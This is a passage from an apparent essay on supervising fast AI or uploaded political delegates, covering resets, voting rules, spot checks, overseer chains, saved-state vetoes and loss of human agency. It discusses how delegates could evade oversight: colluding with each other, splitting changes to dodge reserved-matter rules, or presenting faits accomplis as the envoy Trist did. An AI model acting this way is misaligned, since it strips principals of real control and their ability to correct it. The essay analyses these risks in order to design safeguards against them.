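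On Parfit's view, the harm should depend mostly on how much the ending erases. An hour-old copy loses only an hour, but a delegate reset to its saved state after 20 years loses two decades of friendships and convictions. If it wants to keep them, a forced reset is hard to distinguish from killing it. Shorter terms reduce the loss from each ending but require many more endings. At 500 votes per subjective year and s = 1,000, a principal who used a new copy for each vote would end 500,000 copies per calendar year, compared with 50 resets for terms of 20 subjective years.

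Retirement is a cheap alternative for long-serving delegates. Hanson estimates that the cost of running an upload is roughly proportional to its speed, so a retiree living at human speed would cost a thousandth as much as a working delegate at s = 1,000. If one delegate retired every subjective century, the retirees would together cost as much as the working delegate after 100 calendar years. Giving every single-vote copy the same retirement would cost as much as 500 working delegates by the end of the first year. The principal could store those copies instead of deleting them, which would make it possible to compensate them later.

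Finnveden and colleagues say that frequent resets would raise severe ethical problems if applied to human minds. They think it may be possible to design AIs that resets wouldn't harm. If so, this is a strong reason to prefer AI delegates to uploaded humans, because resetting a delegate is the most direct way to keep it loyal.

### A vote for the delegate

A delegate that is a person would also live under the laws it helps make. Without a vote of its own, it could advance its interests only through its principal's vote, which would give it a reason to be disloyal. But giving every mind a vote would let people buy elections by making copies.

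Suppose a town has 10,000 human residents, and 100 of them have an upload that runs at s = 1,000. Then one resident makes another 10,000 copies.

| Voting rule | Humans' votes at first | Uploads' votes at first | Uploads' votes after the copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only humans vote | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| One vote per mind | 10,000 | 100 | 10,100 |
| One vote per original human, shared equally with all copies | 9,950 | 50 | 50.5 |
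| Votes in proportion to speed | 10,000 | 100,000 | 10.1 million |

Hanson thinks one vote per upload would work badly, and that weighting votes by speed is feasible but would require intrusive monitoring. He is describing politics among uploads, but in a society that also included humans, weighting votes by speed would give even the first 100 uploads ten times as many votes as all the humans.

Sharing one vote among an original and their copies removes the incentive to make more copies. This also fits Bostrom and Shulman's suggestion that closely related digital minds might have some rights collectively. But a principal would lose half their vote as soon as they appointed an upload, and after 500 subjective years the two might agree on very little. A waiting period wouldn't help much, because an upload at s = 1,000 would live through 18 subjective years in less than a week.

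Bostrom and Shulman accept that there can be practical reasons for the law to treat beings with the same moral status differently. For example, copies from illegal mass replication might have less political power than similar minds created lawfully. A society could therefore license copying and give a vote to each upload it had approved, much as countries do with new citizens. Humans would then know in advance how many voters they were adding.

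Even with a vote, an upload would experience millennia between elections, so its daily treatment would depend far more on whether it could leave its job, and whether anyone would notice if its principal didn't let it. Bostrom and Shulman point out that someone could imprison or abuse a digital mind inside a private computer without anyone else seeing. They think society may need something like child protection services for such minds, with the power to inspect privately owned machines. To protect the owners' privacy, the inspector could be a digital mind that reports whether it found a crime and then deletes its memories of the visit. If the inspector were also a person, someone would have to ask whether it objected to this arrangement.

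## Can slow people supervise fast delegates?

A principal needs time to answer a delegate's questions, check its past work or decide whether to dismiss it. At s = 1,000, a delegate that waits one day for an answer loses 2.7 years of its own time, so it can't consult its principal often and still keep up with digital politics.

### The price of asking

Suppose a delegate stops work whenever it asks a question and starts again when the answer arrives. If it asks k questions per year of work and waits w subjective years for each answer, the share of its time that it spends working is

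1 / (1 + k × w).

At s = 1,000, this gives:

| Questions per year of work | Answer after five minutes | After one hour | After one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One every ten years | 99.9% | 99% | 79% |
| 1 | 99% | 90% | 27% |
| 12 | 90% | 42% | 3% |

These figures are a worst case, because a delegate could work on other business while it waits for an answer. But it can't act on the matter it asked about, and the other parties may settle that matter without it.

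A delegate should ask only when a mistake would cost more than the delay. Let q be the chance that it would guess its principal's answer wrongly, L the cost of acting on a wrong guess, and D the cost of waiting. Asking is worthwhile if

q × L > D.

L is the same at any speed, but D grows in proportion to s. Suppose the principal loses 1% of L for each subjective year of silence. If a reply takes one day, the delegate should ask whenever it is more than 2.7% likely to be wrong at s = 1,000, but only when it is more than 27% likely to be wrong at s = 10,000. Even a perfectly loyal delegate would therefore have good reason to consult less as politics sped up.

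The delegate also has to estimate q for itself. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, calls this kind of decision the "activation problem", in which an assistant with a standing mandate has to judge whether to act, ask, wait or deliberately do nothing. The paper is theoretical and includes no experiments, so it doesn't show how well an AI would judge. A delegate that has misread its mandate would probably be confident in its answer and wouldn't ask.

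### What spot checks find

Checking a delegate's work afterwards doesn't hold it up. If a fraction b of its acts breach the mandate and the principal reviews n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one breach is

1 − (1 − b)ⁿ.

If one act in 1,000 is a breach, a principal who reviews 50 acts has only about a 5% chance of finding one. A 95% chance would take about 3,000 reviews. At five minutes per review and an hour of reviewing a day, that would take the principal 250 days, or about 685 years of the delegate's time if it runs 1,000 times faster.

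A delegate that casts 500 votes per subjective year casts about 1,370 per calendar day. A principal who reads 12 of them a day would find the first breach after 83 days on average, by which time the delegate would have committed more than a hundred. Most people would read fewer than 12, judging by how few Habermolt users ever revised their agents' opinions.

Principals can find many more breaches by pooling the results of their reviews. If a million people's delegates share a flaw that affects one act in 1,000, and each person reviews 12 acts a day, together they will see about 12,000 breaches on the first day. Shared flaws, which stop copies from checking each other effectively, are the easiest to find this way, provided that people recognise breaches and somebody collects the complaints. Pooling helps little with a fault in a single delegate, or with a disastrous vote that happens once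 in a century.

A principal can also have software pick out the riskiest acts. How much this helps depends on how much likelier a selected act is to be a breach than a random one:

| Selected acts compared with random ones | Chance that 50 reviews find a breach |
|---|---|
| Never breaches, because the software overlooks this kind | 0% |
| Equally likely to be breaches | 5% |
| 10 times as likely | 39% |
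| 20 times as likely | 64% |
| 100 times as likely | 99.5% |

The gains are large, but they depend on breaches looking different from ordinary acts, and on the delegate being unable to learn what the software flags. The software also mustn't share the delegate's misunderstandings, as it easily could if both were built on the same model. It would make sense to choose some of the reviews at random, perhaps 10 of the 50. Ten random reviews will rarely catch a breach for any one principal, but across many principals they would reveal which breaches the software misses.

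### A recalled envoy

Governments and companies have often had to rely on agents they couldn't reach in time. In 1847, during the Mexican-American War, President Polk sent Nicholas Trist, the State Department's chief clerk, to negotiate a peace. Polk later decided to recall him because he feared that Trist's presence made the United States look too eager to settle, according to *Nicholas Philip Trist*. The order took six weeks to arrive, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day the Treaty of Guadalupe Hidalgo is signed*. A delegate running at s = 1,000 would live through six weeks in about an hour.

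The letter reached Trist on 16 November. He thought the chance of peace might be lost if he went home, so he ignored the letter, opened talks in December and signed a treaty on 2 February 1848. *Instructions or No Instructions* (2020), a chapter of the book *Rogue Diplomats*, says that he obtained all the territory Polk had originally authorised him to demand, for $15 million instead of the expected $30 million. But by then Polk wanted more territory. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Remembering the 1848 Treaty of Guadalupe Hidalgo* explains that his ambitions had grown when American troops captured Mexico City.

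In his *Special Message* to the Senate on 29 February, Polk condemned Trist's disobedience but stood by his own recommendation that the Senate ratify the treaty with some changes. He reasoned that the boundary was substantially the one he had authorised in April, and that rejecting the treaty would probably prolong the war. Polk still had the right to disown what Trist had done, but Trist had reduced his options to this treaty or more fighting.

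Punishment didn't deter Trist, who was later arrested and spent the rest of his life in dead-end jobs. *Instructions or No Instructions* largely credits his success to a lifelong inability to defer to authority, which is hardly a quality to look for in a delegate. The case is also a poor guide to how disobedience usually turns out, since envoys who defy their orders and fail are less likely to have books written about them. (Mexico, which lost the land, might not count it as a success either.)

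### Company servants in Asia

The English East India Company had this problem with thousands of employees for more than two centuries. Letters between its directors in London and its employees in Asia took six to eight months each way, so the directors could wait 12 to 16 months for a reply. A delegate at s = 1,000 would experience that much time in 9 to 12 hours.

Erikson and Bearman (2006), in *Malfeasance and the Foundations for Global Trade*, studied 4,572 voyages of the English East India Company. Captains had orders to collect goods and sail home, but many stayed on for months, using the company's ships to trade between Asian ports for their own profit. The company leased its ships, and late fees probably consumed up to 36% of its profits in some seasons. The directors found it hard to tell dishonesty from bad luck, and any punishment came years late.

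They tried oaths and bonds, sums of money that an employee would forfeit for breaking the rules, but neither worked. Edward Barlow, a first mate in 1682, described having to give both, and left it to his colleagues' consciences to judge how well they had kept their word. He later became a private trader himself.

The company then allowed much of what it couldn't prevent, and by 1680 it had left trade within Asia to individuals. Hejeebu (2005), in *Contract Enforcement in the English East India Company*, argues that private trade and the threat of dismissal made the company's contracts work, and that salaries and bonds did little. An employee making a fortune from private trade had a lot to lose by being sent home. Erikson and Bearman are more critical of the allowances, which gave captains a reason to delay their return, but they find that the captains' detours connected separate Asian markets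 and eventually strengthened the company.

In her later book on the subject, Erikson estimated that captains chose nearly half of their ports based on information from other crews and less than a fifth based on formal orders (summarised in Ruef, 2015, *Review of Between Monopoly and Free Trade*). Ruef points out that this may understate how often captains followed orders, because the orders often named a whole region and Erikson counted only the region's largest English trading post.

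The Dutch East India Company kept tighter control, barring individuals from trading within Asia and running its operations from a single headquarters at Batavia, now Jakarta. According to Erikson and Bearman, Batavia became corrupt, siphoned off profits and missed the chance to trade directly with China. They draw on a 1996 article by the sociologist Julia Adams, who found that Dutch controls broke down as the English gave the company's employees more ways to send money home, so that those who had enriched themselves no longer needed the company's help to enjoy the proceeds. The directors also undermined their own rules. *The Independent Fiscaals of the VOC. 1689–1719* (1985) notes that they gave relatives comfortable posts in Asia while banning private trade, and that nobody can draw a sharp line between what they allowed and what they forbade.

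On this evidence, agents stayed loyal when their own fortunes depended on keeping the job, and promises made before departure did little to keep them loyal. That lesson is hard to apply to AI delegates. Dismissal would not matter to an AI with no aims of its own, and an AI that valued its position enough to fear dismissal would be more dangerous for other reasons. An upload might care about keeping its job, especially if good service earned it a comfortable retirement.

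The companies also judged success by profit, so a disobedient captain could still be good for business. Profit wouldn't make up for a delegate trading away its principal's religious freedom. And a captain aged no faster than his employers, while a delegate has centuries in which to drift. But a principal might be able to read a delegate's mind and keep a copy of it from the day it started work, which the directors couldn't do with a captain.

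### Summaries and slower overseers

A second AI could read the delegate's full record and write the principal a daily summary. This AI would have a lot of power, even though it would decide only what the principal hears about. At 1,370 votes a day, a 1,000-word summary would have less than one word per vote.

The summary can also mislead if the record behind it is incomplete. Fassotte (2022), in *Infromation Management Across a Dispersed Geography*, studied letters that the Dutch company's officials sent between Surat in India, Batavia and Amsterdam from 1647 to 1650. The company devoted significant resources to managing information, but its agents shared what suited their own interests where they could. An AI that summarised letters like those would repeat their omissions unless it could also read the original votes and treaties, and the other parties' accounts of them.

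Someone then has to check the summary, which is easier than supervising the delegate directly because a person can compare one claim with the record in a few minutes. The principal could also commission summaries from two different companies and look into any disagreements, though this wouldn't reveal an event that both left out. For people who can't check anything themselves, Bostrom and Shulman suggest chains of trust, in which each person relies on some authority that can verify that an AI is honest. If AIs approved by different authorities agree, people have reason to believe them, though less reason if the authorities all used the same test.

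Another possibility is a chain of overseers running at intermediate speeds, say s = 10 and s = 100. Each would review the work of the next faster mind, correct what it could and pass the rest up towards the principal. This would make consultation much quicker for the delegate. If a question takes the answerer an hour to consider, a delegate at s = 1,000 waits, by its own clock, ten hours for the faster overseer, about four days for the slower one and six weeks for the principal.

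Slow overseers also have less time to drift. After six calendar months, when the delegate has lived 500 years, one overseer has lived 50 years and the other only 5, so the slower one's appointment is still fairly recent to it. But an overseer can review everything done by a mind ten times faster only if reviewing an act takes at most a tenth as long as performing it. Otherwise it has to review only a sample or run extra copies of itself.

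Batavia was an overseer of this kind, and it shows how one can go wrong. Fassotte cites Adams's argument that a principal who gives an agent military or political power may create a rival principal. A safer overseer could stop a delegate but not negotiate in its place. The chain ends with the human principal, so the checking isn't endless, but the principal sees only what both overseers pass on. If each passes on 90% of the breaches that reach it, the principal sees 81%. If the overseers are slower copies of the delegate, they may pass on none of the breaches caused by its misreading of the mandate.

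### Expiry dates and reserved matters

Polk's order had to travel to Mexico to take effect, whereas a mandate with a fixed expiry date ends without any message. The delegate loses authority on that date unless the principal renews it.

A delegate can keep running after its mandate expires. Ferreira distinguishes revoking an agent's mandate from shutting the agent down, and notes that different parties, such as a customer and a software company, may hold the two powers. An expired delegate might go on making deals if others let it, as the Mexican commissioners did when they negotiated with Trist knowing that Polk had recalled him. A digital assembly could prevent this by having its voting system reject anyone without a current mandate.

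A mandate can expire by the clock without anyone's judgement, so expiry hardly needs checking. Renewal needs both judgement and checking, but the principal has to rely on summaries or spot checks, and may simply renew out of habit. If a million people get the same misleading summary, they will all renew. Short terms also cause problems. With weekly renewal at s = 1,000, each term lasts 19 subjective years, and a person who spent two weeks in hospital could go unrepresented for 38 subjective years. A delegate that expected to lose its mandate might also rush to sign agreements before the deadline, and expiry, like a reset, wouldn't cancel them.

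Reserving some matters for human decision would give people a say before an agreement takes effect. A delegate could negotiate and recommend, but the principals would decide any proposal on a reserved matter. The rule has to bind the whole assembly, because if only one principal insists on deciding personally, the others' delegates will vote without waiting. If the bill is suspended for everybody, no one is disadvantaged by taking a week to decide. Twelve such votes a year would come 83 subjective years apart for the delegates, so the list of reserved matters would have to be short.

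Irreversible decisions are the obvious candidates for human supervision. Bostrom and Shulman advise against making many specific permanent choices early, particularly ones that could mistakenly remove the will to reverse them, such as a law that made every delegate more devoted to the present constitution.

Delegates could get around the list by splitting a large change into small ones, none of which seems to belong on it. They could also do what Trist did and leave people with no good alternative. People would then keep their formal authority but lose much of their real power. Somebody also has to decide which bills are covered. If one AI does this, people never get to vote on the bills it wrongly leaves out. The assembly could instead let any tenth of the delegates send a bill to a human vote, with a limit on how often they could use this power to cause delay. A minority that noticed a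 problem could then force a vote, but this safeguard would fail if all the delegates misread the bill in the same way.

### Rivals as informers

Other people's delegates are fast enough to watch a delegate at work, and they know the politics. They could report suspicious conduct to that delegate's principal or to an inspector, who would decide what to do. They would have good reason to report lies and broken promises, because these hurt them directly.

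Rivals would have no reason to report a delegate that gave too much away. If a pensioner's delegate secretly accepts a cut, the insurer on the other side benefits. Rivals also can't compare a delegate's conduct with its mandate unless they know the mandate, and publishing it would reveal the worst deal the principal would accept.

Familiarity may also be a problem. East India Company ships' officers carried home market reports prepared by traders in Asia, and Erikson and Bearman think that long periods at close quarters probably made it easier for officers to collude. Delegates who have worked together for subjective decades might likewise protect each other. They might also make false accusations to get rid of a strong negotiator, so someone would have to judge delegates' reports about each other, and that judge would need checking too. If all the delegates run on one model, they will all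 mistake a shared misreading of pension law for normal practice.

### Vetoes by saved states

Bostrom and Shulman propose that earlier saved states of a digital mind could approve or veto later changes to it after observing their effects. They are concerned that someone might accept a change of motives without foreseeing its drawbacks, and that the new motives would then protect themselves by making the person unwilling to change back. They don't spell out a procedure, but for a delegate it might work like this:

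1. The principal examines the delegate when appointing it and stores a copy.
2. At intervals, an overseer starts up the copy and shows it how the delegate's aims and methods have changed, and with what results.
3. The copy approves the changes or vetoes them. After a veto, the delegate returns to its last approved state.
4. The stored original stays as it was, ready for the next review.

The judge in this design runs at the delegate's speed, so it could deliberate for a subjective month in 43 calendar minutes. It also can't drift between reviews.

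Whether a review catches drift depends on which saved version of the delegate does the judging. Suppose the delegate moves one step away from its mandate each year, and any version of it will accept changes of up to two steps. If last year's version always judges, the delegate passes every review and ends the century 100 steps away. The original would object in the third year, but it may also veto changes the delegate needs to understand politics a century later.

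Like any fresh copy, the saved state can be misled by whoever briefs it, and its predictability makes this worse. Bostrom and Shulman warn that attackers could experiment on exact copies of a digital mind to find its psychological weaknesses, then use a perfected attack on every copy. A saved state starts up in the same condition each time, so a briefing that once got it to approve a bad change can be used again. If a million people's delegates came from one saved state, the same briefing might work on all of them.

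In this design, the chain of checkers ends with a mind that the principal examined in person. But, as with resets, the saved state also contains any flaw that the examination missed.

A society could use several of these checks together. Suppose three checks each miss 10% of breaches. If they fail independently, only one breach in 1,000 gets past all three. If half of each check's misses come from a flaw they all share, about 5% get past, and adding ten more checks with the same flaw would barely reduce that figure. People therefore have a reason to keep reading a few of their delegate's acts, chosen at random. They will miss most breaches, but their blind spots are likely to differ from the AIs'.

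## Do people who act through delegates still have agency?

Suppose engineers and governments have solved every problem discussed so far, so that each person's delegate tries to do what that person wants, is good at politics, and is exactly as strong as everyone else's. People then get roughly the laws they would have asked for, but it is less clear what part they play in making them.

### Authorising, judging and being served

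In *The Concept of Representation*, Hanna Pitkin distinguished several meanings of representation. *Political Representation* summarises them, and three matter here. Authorisation is how a representative gets the position. Accountability is constituents' ability to punish a representative who ignores their wishes, or the representative's responsiveness to constituents. Substantive representation is what the representative does on constituents' behalf and in their interest.

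Authorising delegates and holding them to account are the only parts of representation that require the principal to do anything. A guardian can represent a two-year-old's interests very well, and nobody concludes that the child has political agency. But someone could appoint and dismiss delegates every morning and still be badly served, because authorisation and accountability set no standard for how well a delegate behaves. Loyal, competent delegates guarantee good service, however much or little the principal does.

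According to *Political Representation*, Pitkin would let representatives act independently as long as people can still authorise them and hold them to account.

Accountability can also mean giving an explanation. Jane Mansbridge distinguishes narrative accountability, in which the representative explains and the public listens, from deliberative accountability, in which both ask questions and find out whether they still agree. Her example of purely narrative accountability is the US Supreme Court's published opinions. A fast delegate could easily write an opinion for every vote it casts, but a conversation with its principal would take up much more of the delegate's own time.

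### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Shareholders have formal authority over a company's directors but limited control of them. Executives may in turn dominate the directors, and often approve whatever their own divisions propose. A president has real authority over only a few of the executive branch's decisions.

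A principal with formal authority can always overrule an agent. But if the agent knows much more and wants roughly the same things, the principal does better to accept its proposal than to risk choosing something worse.

In their model, the principal learns enough to choose well with probability E, and the agent does so with probability e. An informed principal picks the best option and gets a benefit B. An uninformed principal accepts the proposal of an informed agent, which is worth αB on average, where α measures how closely their preferences match. If neither is informed, nothing happens. The principal therefore expects

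EB + (1 − E)eαB,

minus the cost of learning.

Aghion and Tirole's agents fall short of α = 1 because they have interests of their own. A loyal delegate could fall short because it sometimes guesses wrong. With B = 1, α = 0.9 and e = 0.95, the model gives:

| Chance that the principal is informed, E | Principal decides | Delegate decides | Nothing happens | Expected benefit before learning costs |
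|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 47.5% | 2.5% | 0.93 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 85.5% | 4.5% | 0.87 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 94% | 5% | 0.86 |

Between the first row and the last, the principal loses 98% of the decisions but only 8% of the benefit. The last row is also roughly what a fast delegate would allow, since a principal who spends an hour a day deciding 12 of a delegate's 1,370 votes has an E of just under 0.01.

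People in this position are served well but have little control. The model may even overstate what they lose, because it is based on the assumption that an informed principal always chooses best, when a competent delegate might choose better.

The model also leaves out any value people place on deciding for themselves. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asked people what they would want AI agents to do in everyday life and at work. Respondents distinguished carrying out a task from having authority over important decisions, and they valued taking part in some activities for its own sake. If making a decision oneself were worth an extra 0.2 in the model, the drop in E from 0.5 to 0.01 would leave the principal worse off by 0.17 instead of 0.07.

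People who have formal authority but not real authority can also be left with the blame. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes "moral crumple zones", in which a person with no meaningful control over an outcome serves to absorb the liability. Under some future constitution, a citizen might be answerable for a treaty that their delegate signed while they were asleep. Aghion and Tirole note growing support among legal specialists for liability rules that consider real authority, so that a director who oversees only a few activities would be held more responsible for them.

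### Why good delegates leave people knowing less

The principal also chooses how much to learn. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal keeps learning until the cost of a little more knowledge equals its expected benefit:

(1 − αe)B = marginal cost of raising E.

The left side shrinks as the delegate improves. It is 0.75 with a mediocre delegate (α = 0.5 and e = 0.5) and 0.145 with the delegate in the table. If the marginal cost rises in proportion to E, the principal with the mediocre delegate will be informed roughly five times as often as the principal with the better one. With a perfect delegate, the left side is zero and the principal has no practical reason to learn anything.

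Urgency makes this worse. In a second version of the model, the principal can investigate a proposal before approving it, but gets no benefit from it in the meantime. Suppose the principal needs a day on average to work out the best choice, with the same chance of succeeding at any moment. The principal loses 0.9 of a day's benefit for each day of waiting, while a success adds 0.1 for every day the law remains in force. Investigating is worthwhile only if the law will last more than nine days, or about 25 subjective years at s = 1,000, and many laws might not last that long.

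Aghion and Tirole argue that employees who expect to be overruled put less effort into finding good projects, so a boss can gain by being too busy to interfere. This reason for leaving agents alone applies less to AI, because an AI with no aims beyond its task wouldn't become discouraged, though an uploaded human might if its principal kept rejecting the treaties it drafted over a few subjective decades.

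People who stop deciding may also lose the ability to decide. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 experts, treats loss of human agency as a separate risk, which includes people delegating key decisions to AI and becoming "cognitively enfeebled". Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) reported a similar concern in describing a framework by the economist Susan Athey and her colleagues for deciding when to give AI authority. People who rely on an AI system may "fall asleep at the wheel". E would then fall even for decisions that the principal still had time to consider.

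### Acting through other people

There is a good case that acting through delegates doesn't remove people's agency. A president can end a war even though generals and diplomats do nearly all the work. A client who tells a lawyer to settle has made the decision that matters, even though the lawyer writes the whole agreement. Similarly, someone who tells a delegate to put religious freedom ahead of income has set the purpose of thousands of votes.

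The percentages in the table weight every decision equally. Suppose a delegate faces 1,000 decisions, and ten of them together matter as much as the other 990. A principal who makes those ten has made 1% of the decisions but settled half of what was at stake.

Counting how often principals intervene can also understate their control. Aghion and Tirole point out that agents don't bother to propose what they know their superiors will reject. If a delegate never offers a pension cut because its mandate forbids one, the principal is controlling it without overruling it.

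Aghion and Tirole also distinguish a superior who chooses to leave small matters to subordinates from one who approves everything for lack of information. Two people might each decide 1% of their delegates' votes, one because the rest seem unimportant and the other because the rest are too hard to understand. The first person seems to have much more agency.

Rousseau thought the English were free only while electing their parliament. On that view, citizens with fast delegates would be free for one day in every 4,000 subjective years of politics. *Acting Through Others* (Maliks 2009) defends a Kantian alternative, in which people act through their representatives continuously. It argues that representative government must include this continuous agency to be a proper form of democracy and not just a periodic choice of elites. This is an argument about what democracy requires, and some governments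 with elections may not meet the requirement.

Agency also doesn't seem to require close attention. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways people could permanently lose influence, holds that people can have meaningful agency without supervising every action or understanding every part of a system, as long as they keep realistic means of restoring their influence. Most people don't know how their water supply works, but they can complain about it and vote out a council that contaminates it.

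Ends and means become harder to distinguish over a long negotiation. "Protect my income" sounds like an end, but the delegate might achieve it by trading away the principal's right to elect the people who set taxes. Many principals would regard that right as an end too, but might not have thought to mention it. The delegate would probably also pick out the ten decisions in 1,000 that matter most.

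### Can a loyal delegate use up its principal's options?

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that AI can reduce people's agency by doing what they want. They define agency as having worthwhile goals to choose from in the future and the ability to achieve them. Someone can therefore be very satisfied now and still have lost agency, if satisfying them has left fewer goals they could choose later.

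Complicated wishes are hard to predict and fulfil, so an AI that seeks people's approval can win it more easily if they come to want simpler things. Mitelut and colleagues therefore expect such an AI to push people towards simpler wishes, even if it isn't seeking power.

They doubt that people would notice. According to one theory they discuss, the brain predicts the result of an action and compares it with what happens, and a match produces the feeling of being in control. This comparison helps you tell whether you or somebody else moved your arm, but not whether somebody else gave you the idea of moving it.

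Mitelut and colleagues illustrate the danger with simulations in which a person repeatedly chooses among four options with the same average long-run reward. When the person's valuations drifted at random, the person mostly kept using all four options over 10,000 choices. They then added an AI that recommended whichever option it expected the person to value most. Each recommendation shifted the valuations only 1/200 as much as the random influences did, but the person ended up choosing one option almost all the time.

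A nudge that small can matter because nudges in one direction add up, while random influences partly cancel out. After 10,000 random pushes of one unit up or down, a valuation would typically be about 100 units from where it started. Over the same period, 10,000 nudges of 1/200 of a unit in one direction would move it 50 units. A principal who exchanges 12 messages a day with a delegate would reach 10,000 messages in a little over two years.

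The effect that the simulation is meant to warn about is built into it, since its recommendations change what the person values and nothing in the model counteracts this change. Real people have friends who notice when they become narrow, and some people do the opposite of what they are told. A fast delegate also spends most of its time bargaining with other delegates and can influence its principal only through its questions and reports.

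Mitelut and colleagues disagree with supporters of intent alignment partly over what the term means. They describe an intent-aligned AI as one that maximises the approval it expects to get. Supporters can reply that a delegate really trying to do what its principal wants would respect the principal's wish not to be steered. Mitelut and colleagues anticipate this reply and answer that agency needs explicit protection, because people can't reliably detect its loss and so won't penalise an AI for causing it. Their answer seems right for effects that neither the principal nor the delegate is looking for.

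The proposed remedy is to give the AI a second objective. The AI would add up the value of all the goals open to the person and choose the action with the best combination of expected approval and future options. If a goal has become less valuable, the formula multiplies its remaining value by a penalty factor, to prevent a gain in one goal from offsetting the loss of another.

As written, this penalty doesn't always work. Suppose a principal has two goals, a secure income and a say over taxes, each worth 10. A deal would raise the first to 30 and reduce the second to zero. The penalty factor multiplies that zero, so the deal scores 30 however severe the penalty is, more than the original 20. Subtracting a penalty for each point lost would be safer. At three points for every point lost, the deal would score 30 − 30 = 0, and the delegate would turn it down.

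In another simulation by Mitelut and colleagues, a firm limit on how far the AI could change the value of an option kept choices more varied. But they think AI systems will increasingly have to evaluate the effects on agency themselves, because people won't be able to. A delegate would then also have to protect its principal's agency.

### Where wishes come from

Besides the advantages of organisations, Kulveit's other objection to relying on personal delegates was that economic remedies for gradual disempowerment ignore where people's preferences come from. The February 2026 essay *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* develops this objection.

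The title refers to an 1856 prophecy by Nongqawuse, a young Xhosa woman. She had a vision that if her people killed their cattle and destroyed their grain, their ancestors would return with better cattle and drive out the British. The Xhosa killed about 400,000 cattle. A year later about 40,000 people had starved to death, and the disaster ended belief in the prophecy.

Kulveit thinks harmful ideas have until now been limited by their need for human minds to carry them. Ideas vary and some spread better than others, but an idea that destroyed its believers tended to disappear. If AIs begin to pass ideas mainly to one another, that limit will no longer hold. In the same way, a virus that lives mostly in one species can be extremely deadly to another, because it doesn't depend on the second species to spread.

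Delegates could create these conditions. They would talk mostly to each other, for what would feel to them like centuries, and the people they represent would learn about politics largely from them. One commenter on Kulveit's essay imagined uploaded relatives running a thousand copies of themselves, all thinking a thousand times faster than living people and working out how to win those people over.

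A loyal delegate wouldn't help, because it would pursue whatever its principal had come to want. An equal vote wouldn't help either. Kulveit writes, "If the Xhosa had voted, they would have voted to kill the cattle."

The argument is speculative, and its main present-day example is small. In 2024 Google's AI suggested putting glue in pizza sauce, based on an old Reddit joke. A journalist tried it, and AIs soon cited the journalist's article when recommending how much glue to use. Another commenter objected that an idea that can spread without people gains nothing by harming them and may be indifferent to them. Kulveit considers self-destruction less likely than people being persuaded to spend their resources on spreading an idea. One such idea might be that AIs are humanity's rightful successors and should inherit its wealth.

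Another commenter accepted that many people would use their resources badly, but saw this as a matter of degree rather than a special crisis. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* agrees that culture becomes more frightening once it no longer has to keep people economically productive, but finds such routes to disempowerment much less worrying than AIs that seek power. Still, the objection raises a problem that making delegates perfectly faithful wouldn't fix.

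People's wishes also change when they take part in politics. Lechterman, in *The Perfect Politician*, criticises Hidalgo's digital twins for neglecting public debate, which many democratic theorists think people need to develop and test their preferences. Someone who has to defend a view to a neighbour may discover that it was a prejudice. If a delegate does all the arguing, the person it represents might keep the prejudice, which the delegate would then represent accurately.

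There is little evidence on this. In Anthis and colleagues' experiment, people who were represented by an AI revised their budgets almost as much as people who debated in person, so learning what others said may provide some of the benefit of debating. But the experiment was too short to show what would happen to people who stopped arguing about politics for twenty years.

Lechterman also suggests that even if people's wishes were sound and the laws matched them, people might feel alienated from a world that AI ran well on their behalf. Some philosophers value having a voice because it lets people see their society as something they made. Lechterman isn't sure how much this matters, and he cites a 2021 survey in which 51% of Europeans, and more than 75% of people in China, supported replacing at least some politicians with AI.

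### Four tests of agency

Philosophers disagree about what agency is, but people could collect evidence on four questions about it:

1. Would a different wish have changed the outcome? Testers could run the delegates again from a saved state, give some of the principals different wishes, and compare the results.
2. Can the principal understand the main choices? After reading an explanation, the principal should be able to say what they gained, what they gave up and what the leading alternative was.
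3. Can the principal withdraw the mandate before its effects become irreversible? The time needed to notice a decision, think about it and withdraw must be shorter than the time before nobody can undo it.
4. Did the wish form independently of the delegate? Testers could record people's wishes before they get delegates, and later compare them with people whose delegates vote for them but never discuss politics with them.

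On the first test, prediction shouldn't count against agency. Mitelut and colleagues suggest that an AI that predicts enough of a person's choices might be said to pre-empt them, and ask whether people would then still have free will. A waiter who knows what a regular customer will order hasn't taken away the customer's choice, as long as the customer would get something else by asking for it.

The second test can't rely on the principal's approval alone. *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns that people who are asked to verify too much may start approving requests without proper checks. A principal who can explain what they gave up might therefore show more understanding than one who has approved a thousand requests.

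The fourth test must require some independence, but it can't require complete independence, since everybody's wishes come partly from parents, friends and newspapers. As *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* points out, if politicians shape their voters' preferences, those preferences can't serve as an independent standard for judging the politicians. Similarly, a delegate could score perfectly on the first test by persuading its principal beforehand to want whatever it was going to do.

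### A constitution settled over a weekend

Suppose that delegates running at s = 1,000 start talks on a constitutional amendment at 6 p.m. on a Friday. By 9 a.m. on Monday they have negotiated for a little over seven subjective years. Their amendment guarantees everybody an income and moves the power to set taxes from an elected parliament to a permanent board of delegates. It needs the support of 60% of delegates, gets 70%, and takes effect at once. Rosa, a retired teacher, went to bed on Friday without knowing that anyone had proposed it. Her delegate voted for it, correctly judging that she would prefer a secure income to a say over taxes.

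If testers ran the weekend again with only Rosa's wishes changed, her delegate would vote the other way and the amendment would still pass. That leaves her no worse off than in an ordinary election. To learn whether people had influence collectively, testers would have to change many people's wishes at once. If another 15% of principals had opposed the board, support would have been 55% and this version of the amendment would have failed. But the delegates might then have negotiated a different deal that included the same board. If the board appeared in nine reruns out of ten whatever people wanted, their wishes would have had little effect on whether it was included.

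A full rerun at the same speed would take another weekend, though testers could use less computing power by running only a sample of a few thousand delegates. If the delegates were uploads, each rerun would also create people who lived for seven years as part of an experiment.

Rosa could probably pass the second test. She wouldn't need to follow seven years of bargaining to understand that she had gained an income and lost her say over taxes. A good explanation would also include the strongest alternative, perhaps a smaller income under a parliament that kept its powers. She would find it harder to judge why that alternative failed if the reason was a dispute between factions that didn't exist on Friday.

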